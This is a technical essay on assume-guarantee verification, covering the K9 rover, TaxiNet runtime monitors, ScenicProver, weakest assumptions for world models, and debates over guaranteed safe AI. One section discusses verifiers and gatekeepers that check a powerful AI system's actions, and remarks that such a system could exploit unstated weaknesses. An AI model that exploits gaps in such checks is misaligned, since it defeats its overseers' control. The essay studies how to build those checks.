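Model checking can show that a model of the environment satisfies an assumption, but the final code may differ from that model. In *Assume-guarantee Verification of Source Code with Design-Level Assumptions*, Giannakopoulou, Păsăreanu and Cobleigh followed one assumption from the design of the K9 rover's executive to its code.

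The property was the one behind the developer's suspected bug. The resulting assumption required the Executive to hold a mutex from when it read a shared variable until it cleared that variable. The Executive's design satisfied this assumption in the 2002 study but not in this 2004 study, possibly because the researchers analysed several versions of the software. In the 2004 study, if the value was irrelevant, the Executive entered a waiting state that automatically released the mutex before the variable was cleared. The developers fixed this by clearing the variable before waiting.

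The researchers then checked a Java translation of the code, about 7,200 lines long. After the fix, the whole subsystem satisfied the property, but ExecCondChecker failed under the generated assumption. The design model had implicitly included a second assumption, that the Executive always holds the mutex when it uses the variable. The developer had asked for this, and the researchers had verified it separately on the design. The proof succeeded once they added it. A generated assumption is therefore the weakest only for the model it came from, and it omits any assumptions already built into that model.

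The separate checks needed at most 316 MB of memory, compared with 953 MB for checking the subsystem as a whole. The configuration was small, with two threads and a one-step plan, because the model checker could not finish checking anything larger.

### Testing the two sides separately

If the code is too large for model checking, engineers can test it against the assumption. In *assume-guarantee testing*, they run the component in a test environment that follows the assumption and check its traces against the safety property. They also run the real environment's code and check its traces against the assumption. Blundell, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu point out in *Assume-Guarantee Testing* that if both sets of traces pass, combining any trace from one set with any trace from the other is safe. A few separate tests can therefore cover many orderings of events that a test of the assembled system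 might never produce.

However, some combinations of traces are empty. If one trace begins with a call to one function and the other with a call to a different function, the two sides could never have produced these traces together, so checking them gives no information about the system. One way to avoid this is to run the assembled system once and split the recorded trace between the two sides. The two parts are certain to be compatible, and checking them separately can reveal a violation that would occur if independent events happened in another order.

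Blundell and colleagues applied the method to the rover's executive, by then 35,000 lines of C++. One property was that ExecCondChecker must not add events to a queue unless the Executive has sent it conditions to check. The assumption required ExecCondChecker to set a flag before adding an event. In some tests it added events without setting the flag, because a plan can contain empty conditions, which it handled immediately. The tests thus exposed a mismatch between the code and the model used in the earlier proof. Checking the whole system would not have found this mismatch, because the behavior did not violate the property.

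### Statistical evidence

Tests like these can find a problem, but they don't measure how likely a failure is. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines tests with proofs and calculates a lower bound on the probability that the system meets its requirement. The user describes a range of random situations, divides the system into components and gives each component an assume-guarantee contract. The evidence for a contract can be a set of simulations, a proof in Lean, or simply the user's statement that the contract holds with a certain probability.

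When combining contracts, the tool allows for the worst case, in which their failures never coincide. If one contract holds with probability at least 99% and another with probability at least 95%, both hold with probability at least 94%. The user also chooses a confidence level for each bound, and the tool multiplies these levels, assuming the pieces of evidence are independent.

One case study is a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses the median of three distance readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. If the radar and laser are both accurate, the median is accurate whatever the camera's reading. A Lean proof of this covers 35% of the situations, so all the simulation time can go to the other 65%.

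After eight hours of simulation, the tool could guarantee with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59%. Simulating the whole system for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55% at the same confidence. For a drone flying along a wall, the corresponding lower bounds were 99.81% and 99.61%, at 99.9% confidence. The researchers wrote the Lean proofs for the car by hand, which took a long time, while an AI agent, Claude Code, wrote those for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof against a statement that the tool generates from the contract, so it rejects an invalid proof whoever wrote it.

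These probabilities apply to the simulated system and the range of situations the user described. They also depend on the manufacturers' guarantees, which Vin and colleagues assumed to be true. In both studies, the researchers used simple sensor models and chose the sensors' errors. People also wrote the contracts. For simpler models, assumption generation derives them from the requirement on the whole system, but doing so here is future work.

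### Monitoring an environment that nobody can model

Some environments have no adequate model or simulator. For these, Giannakopoulou and colleagues suggested in 2004 that the assumption could run alongside the system as a *runtime monitor* and trigger a recovery action when the environment violates it. The monitor tracks the assumption's current state, looks up each interface action as it happens, and raises an alarm if that state has no transition for the action.

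A monitor must raise the alarm before the component receives a forbidden action, because afterwards hidden steps alone may lead to the error. The monitor must therefore be able to block the action, not just record it.

Monitors are already common in robotics. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a spacecraft arm for catching debris, with 20 formal requirements. The arm's monitors detected faults the researchers had deliberately introduced. Some requirements seemed to hold in simulation, but tests on a physical arm revealed gaps caused by hardware limits. In another project, a monitor checked the distance between a warehouse robot and a person. People wrote the requirements in both projects, so the monitors did not use generated assumptions.

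### An aircraft that steers by camera

The taxiing aircraft mentioned earlier uses a generated assumption as a monitor. TaxiNet, a 24-layer neural network, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A controller uses these estimates to go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

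In Păsăreanu and colleagues' model, the component is the controller and the aircraft dynamics, and the environment is the camera and the network. The interface between them consists of the aircraft's actual position and heading, which the camera captures, and the network's estimates of both, which the controller receives. The model checker found no errors in the component when the estimates were perfect, so any failure in the model must come from perception.

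An LTS needs a finite number of positions. The coarsest grid divides the taxiway into left, middle and right strips about 5.3 metres wide, and the heading into left, straight and right. That gives nine possible estimates.

The 2002 algorithm treats every visible action as something the environment can refuse, but a camera cannot stop an aircraft from moving. If the algorithm were used unchanged, an environment could satisfy the assumption by refusing to observe a dangerous position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore made one change, which was to propagate errors backward over actual positions as well as hidden steps. The only actions the resulting assumption forbids are estimates.

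### One assumption for monitoring and one for requirements

The researchers generated two assumptions. The first mentions only estimates, because the aircraft does not know its actual position while taxiing and relies on the network to estimate it. The smaller alphabet can make this assumption stricter, but it lets a monitor check the assumption using the network's output alone.

The monitor has seven states on the coarsest grid. Suppose the aircraft starts in the middle, pointing straight ahead. If the network wrongly places it on the left, the controller turns right, which puts the aircraft in the right strip, pointing right. From there, going straight would take it off the taxiway, and another right turn would exceed the heading limit. The monitor therefore blocks the six estimates that would make the controller go straight or turn right, and accepts the three that would make it turn left.

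The monitor can do this without seeing the aircraft's position because the model is deterministic. The estimates determine the commands, which determine where the aircraft goes. The model has exactly seven reachable positions, one for each state of the assumption, so in effect the monitor works out the aircraft's position from past commands.

The second assumption mentions both estimates and actual positions. It is unsuitable for monitoring, but it yields *local requirements*, which state what the network may report for a given position. Suppose the aircraft is actually 2.7 to 8 metres right of the centreline and points 11.66 to 35 degrees to the right. The network must then report one of the following:

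- The aircraft is within 2.7 metres of the centreline and points 11.66 to 35 degrees to the right.
- It is 2.7 to 8 metres to the right and points within about 11.7 degrees of straight ahead.
- It is 2.7 to 8 metres to the right and points 11.66 to 35 degrees to the right.

All three make the controller turn left. Here the network may misjudge the distance or the heading, but not both. This standard is looser than the usual one, which counts every departure from the true position as an error, and it leaves more freedom in training.

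If the camera and network meet every local requirement, they satisfy the second assumption and the aircraft is safe in the model. Nobody can yet prove that a network and camera of this kind meet the local requirements, but engineers can test whether they do with single labelled images, whereas testing an assumption over time takes whole sequences. The project's industry partner uses the local requirements to help decide what to require of the network.

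### Finer grids

Păsăreanu and colleagues generated the first assumption on seven grids, using a laptop. They refined only the distance from the centreline and kept three ranges for the heading. These are five of the results:

| Distance intervals | States in component | States in assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 5 | 261 | 13 | 0.13 s |
| 31 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
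| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

The assumption grows in proportion to the number of intervals, so even the largest one is easy to run as a monitor. The component grows much faster, and the last step took 28 times as long for about twice as many intervals. If a grid becomes too fine, engineers can merge estimates that the controller treats alike. On the coarsest grid, for example, the nine estimates produce only three different commands.

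### How often the monitor fires

A monitor that stops the aircraft every few seconds would be useless even if it were safe, so the researchers estimated how often the monitor would fire. They ran the network on 11,108 images and recorded how often it gave each estimate for each actual position. In the probabilities they list, the network's estimate is correct 96.2% of the time when the aircraft is in the middle strip, but only 60.2% in the right strip and 31.9% in the left. They combined these figures with the controller, the dynamics and the monitor in PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems.

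Analysis in PRISM confirmed that the monitored system never breaks either limit in the model. It also showed that the chance of an alarm tends to 1 as the run gets longer. Of the two versions of the network compared, the more accurate one had a much slower rise. Some rise is inevitable when errors keep occurring. If an alarm had a 0.1% chance at each step, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps would be 63%.

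Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the probability of an alarm as a measure of how restrictive the monitor is. But their model of the controller and dynamics is deterministic, so every estimate that the monitor blocks would have led directly to a command that breaks a limit. The probability of an alarm therefore equals the probability that the aircraft would have failed without the monitor. In this model, the alarms come from the network's mistakes, and a more permissive monitor would be unsafe.

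The figures are also calculated as if the network's errors at successive steps were independent once the position is known. Successive pictures of the same taxiway look alike, so real errors may come in runs, which could make alarms either more or less frequent than calculated.

### What happens after an alarm

In the PRISM model, an alarm ends the run in an abort state. A real aircraft keeps moving after an alarm, but the proof no longer covers it once the assumption has failed. In *A Science of CPS Robustness*, Tabuada proposes a different reading of "if the assumption holds, then the guarantee holds", under which a small violation of the assumption may cause only a small violation of the guarantee.

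For the aircraft, an abort might mean braking or handing control to a pilot. Either is safe only if it keeps the aircraft within its limits from every position in which the monitor can fire, including when the aircraft is at the edge of the taxiway and pointing outward. Braking takes distance, and a pilot takes time to react. Engineers could allow for this by treating every position from which the aircraft cannot stop safely as an error and regenerating the assumption. The new monitor would fire earlier and more often. If it rejected even the starting position, braking would not be an adequate fallback.

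Stopping is not always an option either. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone that inspects underground mines and must find its own way back and land if it loses its signal. During that manoeuvre it could hit a wall or, at worst, cause a fire or explosion, so the manoeuvre needed a separate safety analysis.

### What the grid leaves unproved

The guarantee covers the discrete model, in which a turn always moves the aircraft into the next strip. On the coarsest grid, aircraft 3 metres and 7.9 metres right of the centreline count as in the same position, though a small drift would take only the second off the taxiway. To extend the proof to the real aircraft, engineers would have to show that every possible movement corresponds to a step in the model. Păsăreanu and colleagues do not attempt this.

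A finer grid does not resolve this. The assumptions have the sizes one would expect if a turn moved the aircraft by one interval on every grid. With 101 intervals, the aircraft would move about 16 centimetres instead of 5.3 metres. The finer models would then describe a shorter movement at each step rather than describing the same movement more precisely. The heading ranges also stay about 23 degrees wide on every grid.

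The monitor is particularly sensitive to such errors because it infers the position from past commands. If wind or a wet surface pushes the aircraft into another strip, the monitor continues from the wrong position. It may accept an estimate that leads off the taxiway, or block one that would have corrected the error. A model that allowed for several possible movements after each command would avoid this, but the monitor would then have to block every estimate that is dangerous in any possible position, which might leave none to accept. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest extending the method to *hybrid automata*, which combine discrete steps with continuous motion.

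## Stating what a world model must guarantee

The safety proof for the taxiing aircraft covers a simplified taxiway. Like every proof about a physical system, it applies to a model that may be wrong. Some researchers nevertheless want to base the safety of powerful AI systems on such proofs. A weakest assumption determines which errors in their models matter for safety, though it can't correct them.

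### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and others proposed *guaranteed safe AI*, a family of approaches in which a powerful AI system's outputs must pass a check before they can affect the world. The check needs a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A *verifier* establishes that the outputs meet the specification in the world model. The specification can limit the probability of a harmful outcome instead of requiring that it never happen, as Martinez Suñe replied to a critic who wrote that supporters expected failure rates of 0%.

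Supporters accept that no world model is a perfect copy of the world. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that it doesn't need to be. It only has to be a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more. For example, a model in which the temperature is "below 50" can be correct without predicting the exact temperature.

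Ammann now directs a programme on this subject at ARIA, a British public agency that funds research. In the programme's current thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann expects that as AI agents produce more of the proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The thesis calls for tools that expose hidden assumptions and edge cases, and for monitors that compare observations with the model of the environment. These are research goals, and none is yet a method for showing that a world model is sound.

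The programme originally hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only with checks of this kind in place. It now considers international agreement less likely and is starting with cybersecurity, where much of the environment is software. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published, Dalrymple expected many of the AI capabilities the programme needed to arrive soon by default. If they do, writing the proofs may become easier than the rest of the work.

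Under Ammann's condition, a world model must allow at least everything that can really happen. The weakest assumption sets an upper limit on what the model may allow. This upper limit is inferred from the definition of the weakest assumption and is not part of the guaranteed-safe AI proposal. The rest of the argument connecting the two is also an inference from that definition.

### Between reality and the weakest assumption

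Let M be the component, here the AI system or whatever controls its actions. Let E be the real environment and W the world model, and suppose M interacts with both through the same interface actions. Let P be a safety property and A the weakest assumption for M and P over that interface.

A proof against the world model shows that M ‖ W satisfies P. By the definition of A, such a proof can succeed exactly when L(W) ⊆ L(A). It carries over to reality if L(E) ⊆ L(W), because the proof then covers every sequence of actions that the real environment can perform. A usable world model therefore lies between two limits:

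L(E) ⊆ L(W) ⊆ L(A).

A is the loosest usable world model, because any looser model allows a harmful trace and the proof fails. A world model that is both sound and good enough for a proof exists only if the real system is safe, in which case A is one.

The same two limits applied earlier to a sufficient assumption for a known environment M₂. The difference now is that nobody has a complete description of E. But the comparison with A still sorts the possible mistakes by how much they matter:

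- W allows something that never happens. This is harmless if the extra behaviour stays inside A. Otherwise the proof fails, perhaps needlessly.
- W leaves out something that does happen, but which A allows. The proof no longer covers reality, yet the system is still safe. Using A as the world model repairs the proof, and nobody has to study the missing behaviour.
- W leaves out something that does happen and that A forbids. The proof succeeds and the system is unsafe.

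A world model may be wrong about almost anything, as long as the error cannot lead outside A. An engineer with limited time for validation should therefore look for real behaviour that falls outside A, and can ignore most other inaccuracies. This holds only for safety properties, not for liveness.

### A car that keeps its distance

An invented example illustrates such an assumption. One car follows another at a gap of at most 3. At each step, the car ahead either leaves the gap unchanged (*keep*), reduces it by 1 (*near*), or reduces it by 2 (*cut*). A gap of 0 is a collision. If there is no collision, the rear car's controller then widens the gap by 1, unless it is already 3.

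Starting from 3, the gap at the end of a step can only be 3 or 2:

| Gap before the step | After *keep* | After *near* | After *cut* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | collision |

For example, a *cut* from 3 leaves a gap of 1, which the controller widens to 2. A second *cut* from there is a collision, and only a *keep* brings the gap back to 3. Removing the collision gives the weakest assumption, which has two states. In words, at least one *keep* must separate any two *cuts*. (There is no sink state, because the car ahead can do any of the three things at any time.)

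If a world model contains only drivers who never cut in, the proof succeeds because all the model's traces are inside A, but it covers no journey on which somebody does cut in. The car might well be safe on those journeys too, because A allows single cut-ins, but the model is too narrow to show it.

A better model allows a cut only if a *keep* immediately follows it. The proof succeeds again and now covers much more of what happens on a road. This model is still stricter than A, which also allows ⟨cut, near, keep⟩, a sequence that violates the model but endangers no one.

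"Isolated" needs a careful definition. Forbidding two cuts in a row is not enough, because it still allows ⟨cut, near, cut⟩, where the *near* leaves the gap at 2 and the second *cut* causes a collision. A person writing the assumption by hand could easily miss this sequence, but the backward calculation finds it.

Finally, a model with repeated cuts allows any sequence, so it is sound, but the proof fails on ⟨cut, cut⟩. This failure is a false alarm if real drivers never cut twice without a *keep* in between. In that case, the model is too loose and A could replace it. If they sometimes cut twice in a row, the car is unsafe and the proof should fail.

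### How long until the assumption fails

Some drivers surely do cut twice, so it is useful to ask how often. Suppose the steps are independent, with probability 0.9 for *keep*, 0.09 for *near* and 0.01 for *cut*. Let T₃ and T₂ be the average number of steps until the first violation, starting from gaps of 3 and 2 respectively.

From a gap of 3, one step passes, after which the gap is 3 again with probability 0.99 and 2 with probability 0.01:

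T₃ = 1 + 0.99·T₃ + 0.01·T₂, so T₃ = 100 + T₂.

From a gap of 2, a *keep* leads to 3, a *near* leads back to 2, and a *cut* ends the count:

T₂ = 1 + 0.9·T₃ + 0.09·T₂, so 0.91·T₂ = 1 + 0.9·T₃.

Substituting T₃ = 100 + T₂ gives 0.91·T₂ = 91 + 0.9·T₂, so T₂ = 9,100 and T₃ = 9,200. The first violation therefore comes after 9,200 steps on average, or about two and a half hours of driving at one step per second.

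In this example a violation of the assumption is a collision, so the figure is also the average time to a crash. A stricter assumption can be violated without a collision. For the model with isolated cuts, the same calculation gives a first violation after 1,010 steps on average, about nine times sooner, but nine out of ten of these violations are a *near* directly after a *cut*, which is safe in itself. The rate at which that model is wrong therefore greatly overstates how dangerous the car is.

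The figure of 9,200 depends heavily on *cuts* being independent, and in dense traffic one *cut* may well lead to another. Suppose that, from a *cut* until the next *keep*, the chance of another *cut* at each step is 20% instead of 1%, and the chance of a *keep* is 71%. The average time to a crash then falls to 460 steps. Yet *cuts* would still make up only about 1.3% of all steps in the long run, so a survey that counted only *cuts* would show almost no difference. The assumption implies that a survey should instead count pairs of *cuts* without a *keep* between them.

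### What the assumption depends on

It would be a mistake to read "at least one *keep* between any two *cuts*" as a fact about safe roads. It is the weakest assumption for one controller, one property and one set of actions, and changing any of them changes the assumption:

| Change | New weakest assumption |
|---|---|
| the controller can widen the gap by 2 per step | anything is allowed |
| the gap must never fall below 2, even within a step | no cuts |
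| the assumption cannot mention *near* | unchanged |
| the assumption cannot mention *keep* | at most one *cut* in the whole journey |

The last two rows show again how much the alphabet matters. Leaving out *near* loses nothing, because a *near* never changes the gap at the end of a step. Without *keep*, the assumption can't record whether the gap has recovered, and any real road will eventually violate it.

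A more serious limit is that the assumption leaves out beliefs about the physical world that are built into the component's model. The controller in the example widens the gap whenever it tries to, which means that its brakes always work. On an icy road, a *cut* might leave the gap at 1 with no recovery, and a *near* would then be enough for a collision even though the car ahead had satisfied the assumption.

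The remedy is to move the brakes to the environment's side and add an action for a step in which they fail. The weakest assumption then has three states, one for each gap, and at a gap of 1 it allows only *keep*. A world model in guaranteed safe AI should describe everything the AI system affects, so the brakes belong on the environment's side anyway. But the choice is easy to overlook. Păsăreanu and colleagues, for example, put the taxiing aircraft's dynamics on the component's side, so their generated assumption restricts only perception.

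Calculating A also requires an exact model of the component. The controller in the example takes one sentence to describe, but a large neural network has no small exact model. It may be possible to analyse something simpler instead. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, describes *gatekeepers* that stand between a complicated AI system and its actions. The AI system must supply a proof with each solution, and the gatekeeper lets the solution through only if the proof is valid.

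A gatekeeper for the car could be a short program that widens the gap whenever it is below 3, never narrows it, and leaves everything else to the network. The weakest assumption would be the same two-state one as before, whatever the network did. This works because a simple rule keeps the car safe, but for many tasks people want AI systems to do, nobody knows such a rule.

### Evidence that reality fits

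No proof can show that real drivers obey the assumption, however small it is. A proof would need a mathematical description of the drivers, and we would still have to check that real drivers match that description. We can therefore only test the assumption by observation. A single recorded ⟨cut, near, cut⟩ refutes it, but no number of uneventful journeys confirms it.

If 3,000 independent journeys contain no violation, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a violation is below about 1 in 1,000 per journey. This bound applies only to journeys like those in the sample. Snow, a new city or more self-driving cars could change how people drive.

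A runtime monitor also helps less here than for the taxiing aircraft, where it could block a bad estimate before the controller used it. The following car cannot block another driver's *cut*, and by the time a monitor detects the forbidden *cut*, the cars have collided. A monitor for the stricter model with isolated cuts would raise the alarm at the *near* in ⟨cut, near, cut⟩, one step before the crash, but it would also raise many false alarms.

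### The dispute over physical guarantees

Sceptics think the search for sound world models is hopeless outside a few well-understood settings. Zac Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where Dalrymple and others drafted their proposal. In a comment on Ammann's essay, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that it is feasible to build sound overapproximations that still prove something. Hatfield-Dodds considers formal methods a good complement to current practice but wants to see a demonstration before believing stronger claims.

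The two limits on a world model strengthen this objection. We can be sure that a model of human drivers is sound only if it allows everything a driver could physically do, including two cuts in a row, which A forbids. Such a model is too loose for the proof. Research on drivers won't change this, because drivers can in fact make two cuts in a row, so the car in the example has no unconditional guarantee.

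The problem is harder when the AI system deals with people through language. Another commenter asks how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit it. The weakest assumption would have to separate harmful from harmless reactions to every possible message, and it is not obvious how finite-state methods could begin to do this.

Hatfield-Dodds also argues that runtime monitoring would be pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This argument is less convincing, because a proof guarantees only that the system is safe if the environment satisfies the assumption, and a monitor checks whether it does.

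The best reply from the other side is that engineers can change the problem to make it easier to verify. Omohundro points to chip designers, who follow conservative design rules so that their chips behave as intended without a full physical model of each one. He also gives the example of a DNA synthesis machine. Proving that the machine never produces a dangerous sequence seems to require a model of human biology. But if the machine may produce only sequences from a list approved by a biosafety board, the property to prove is that no AI system can make it produce anything else. This property concerns the machine's software and hardware. The proof no longer involves biology, though the board may still make mistakes about which sequences are safe.

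A designer can change the component or the property until the world is likely to satisfy the weakest assumption. In the car example, letting the controller keep a gap of up to 4 instead of 3 makes the car safer, which a year spent studying drivers would not. Each *keep* now cancels one earlier *cut*, and the assumption allows two uncancelled cuts instead of one. With the original independent probabilities, the average time to the first collision rises from 9,200 steps to 828,300, or from two and a half hours to nine and a half days.

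Omohundro adds that a system whose assumptions nobody has written down is no safer. A powerful AI system would be likely to find and exploit every weakness in it. This is a good argument for stating assumptions, but it doesn't show that acceptable ones exist for a given task. They plausibly exist for a DNA synthesiser, but the sceptics have the better case so far when the task is an assistant that talks to millions of people.

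### Assumptions behind published guarantees

Stating assumptions is also far from normal practice. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on *cyber-physical systems*, in which software controls physical equipment. They extracted 321 guarantees and the 423 assumptions that supported them, whether the papers stated these openly or not. They then labelled each assumption by its subject, sometimes with several labels. The labels fell into these groups:

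| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| the model, such as how it simplifies the system or whether it is valid | 53.8% |
| outside conditions, such as other agents, faults or a simulator | 19.0% |
| the physical system, such as its starting state or its actuators | 18.7% |
| sensing and perception | 8.5% |

Safety was the most common kind of guarantee. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind performance guarantees, even though perception errors are a well-known cause of unsafe behaviour. Papers on systems with neural networks rarely stated what properties the networks needed, and typically treated a network as another smooth function.

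Li and colleagues also recorded the kind of language each assumption would need. Of the 2,299 language features they recorded, 3.0% were temporal logics and 0.6% were state machines. Conditions on the order of events, the kind that assumption generation produces, are therefore almost absent from this literature. One exception is in a paper on controllers that sometimes miss a measurement. Its safety guarantee holds if at most *k* measurements are missing in any window of a given length, a condition similar to the rule about cuts.

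These percentages describe what researchers write, and engineers may well check more. The labelling was manual, and some assumptions about sensing may have fallen under the broad label for simplifications in the model. The survey also left out research on how people interact with such systems, which probably partly explains why assumptions about human behaviour were so rare.

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers state what their guarantees require of sensors and perception, and test how far those requirements can be relaxed. A weakest assumption would show exactly how far. They also describe an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee, but their formula only makes it sufficient: if the proof holds for the model and the assumption is true, the real system has the property. A weakest assumption would resolve this mismatch, because only it is both necessary and sufficient.

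### Losing confidence in a new environment

A different response to an uncertain world model is to keep the proof and report how far to trust it. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, do this for systems that estimate their position from images. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect position estimates in a known environment and build a probabilistic model. Each transition gets a range of probabilities instead of a single number, wide enough to contain the true value with a chosen confidence.
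2. Use a model checker to find the lowest probability of success that these ranges permit.
3. Collect estimates in the new environment, and calculate how probable it is that its true error rates lie within the ranges.

The result is a nested statement, for example that with 70% confidence, the system succeeds with probability at least 58%. In a new environment, the probability bound stays at 58% but the confidence falls.

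Peper and colleagues tested this on a simulated agent that has to reach a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of where the target is. In the original environment, the agent always succeeded, and the calculated confidence was between 65% and 78% on four sets of data. They then created ten environments in which the estimates were off by a fixed amount. The agent's success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence fell to zero in all ten. The confidence clearly separated the original environment from the altered ones, but all ten were badly altered. The researchers excluded smaller changes, where a warning would be most valuable, because they could not tell whether these were outside the model.

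The experiments also show the two limits on a world model. Demanding more confidence in the first step widens the ranges, which makes the new environment more likely to lie within them. But the model checker must then account for more bad cases, so the guaranteed probability of success falls. A coarse model also lowers this guarantee. When Peper and colleagues divided the area into squares 1 unit wide, they could guarantee success with a probability of only 3.6%. With squares half as wide, the figure was 99.98%. The agent was the same in both cases, and the first figure was lower because the coarser model allowed too many behaviours.

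The confidence figure is the median over all positions in the model, so it can stay high even if the model is badly wrong for nearly half of them, including the most dangerous ones. The theorem behind the nested statement applies only to a more conservative calculation. The method has also been hard to scale. Both test systems had only two state variables, but their models already had about 16,000 and 23,000 transitions.

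The third step compares the new environment with the world model, not with the loosest condition that would keep the system safe. A camera with smaller errors could therefore lower the confidence, because its error rates would also lie outside the ranges. Probabilistic systems may have no single weakest assumption to use instead. The method also takes the controller and the dynamics as known, so the third step examines only the estimates, and the confidence would not change if the brakes began to fail in the new environment.
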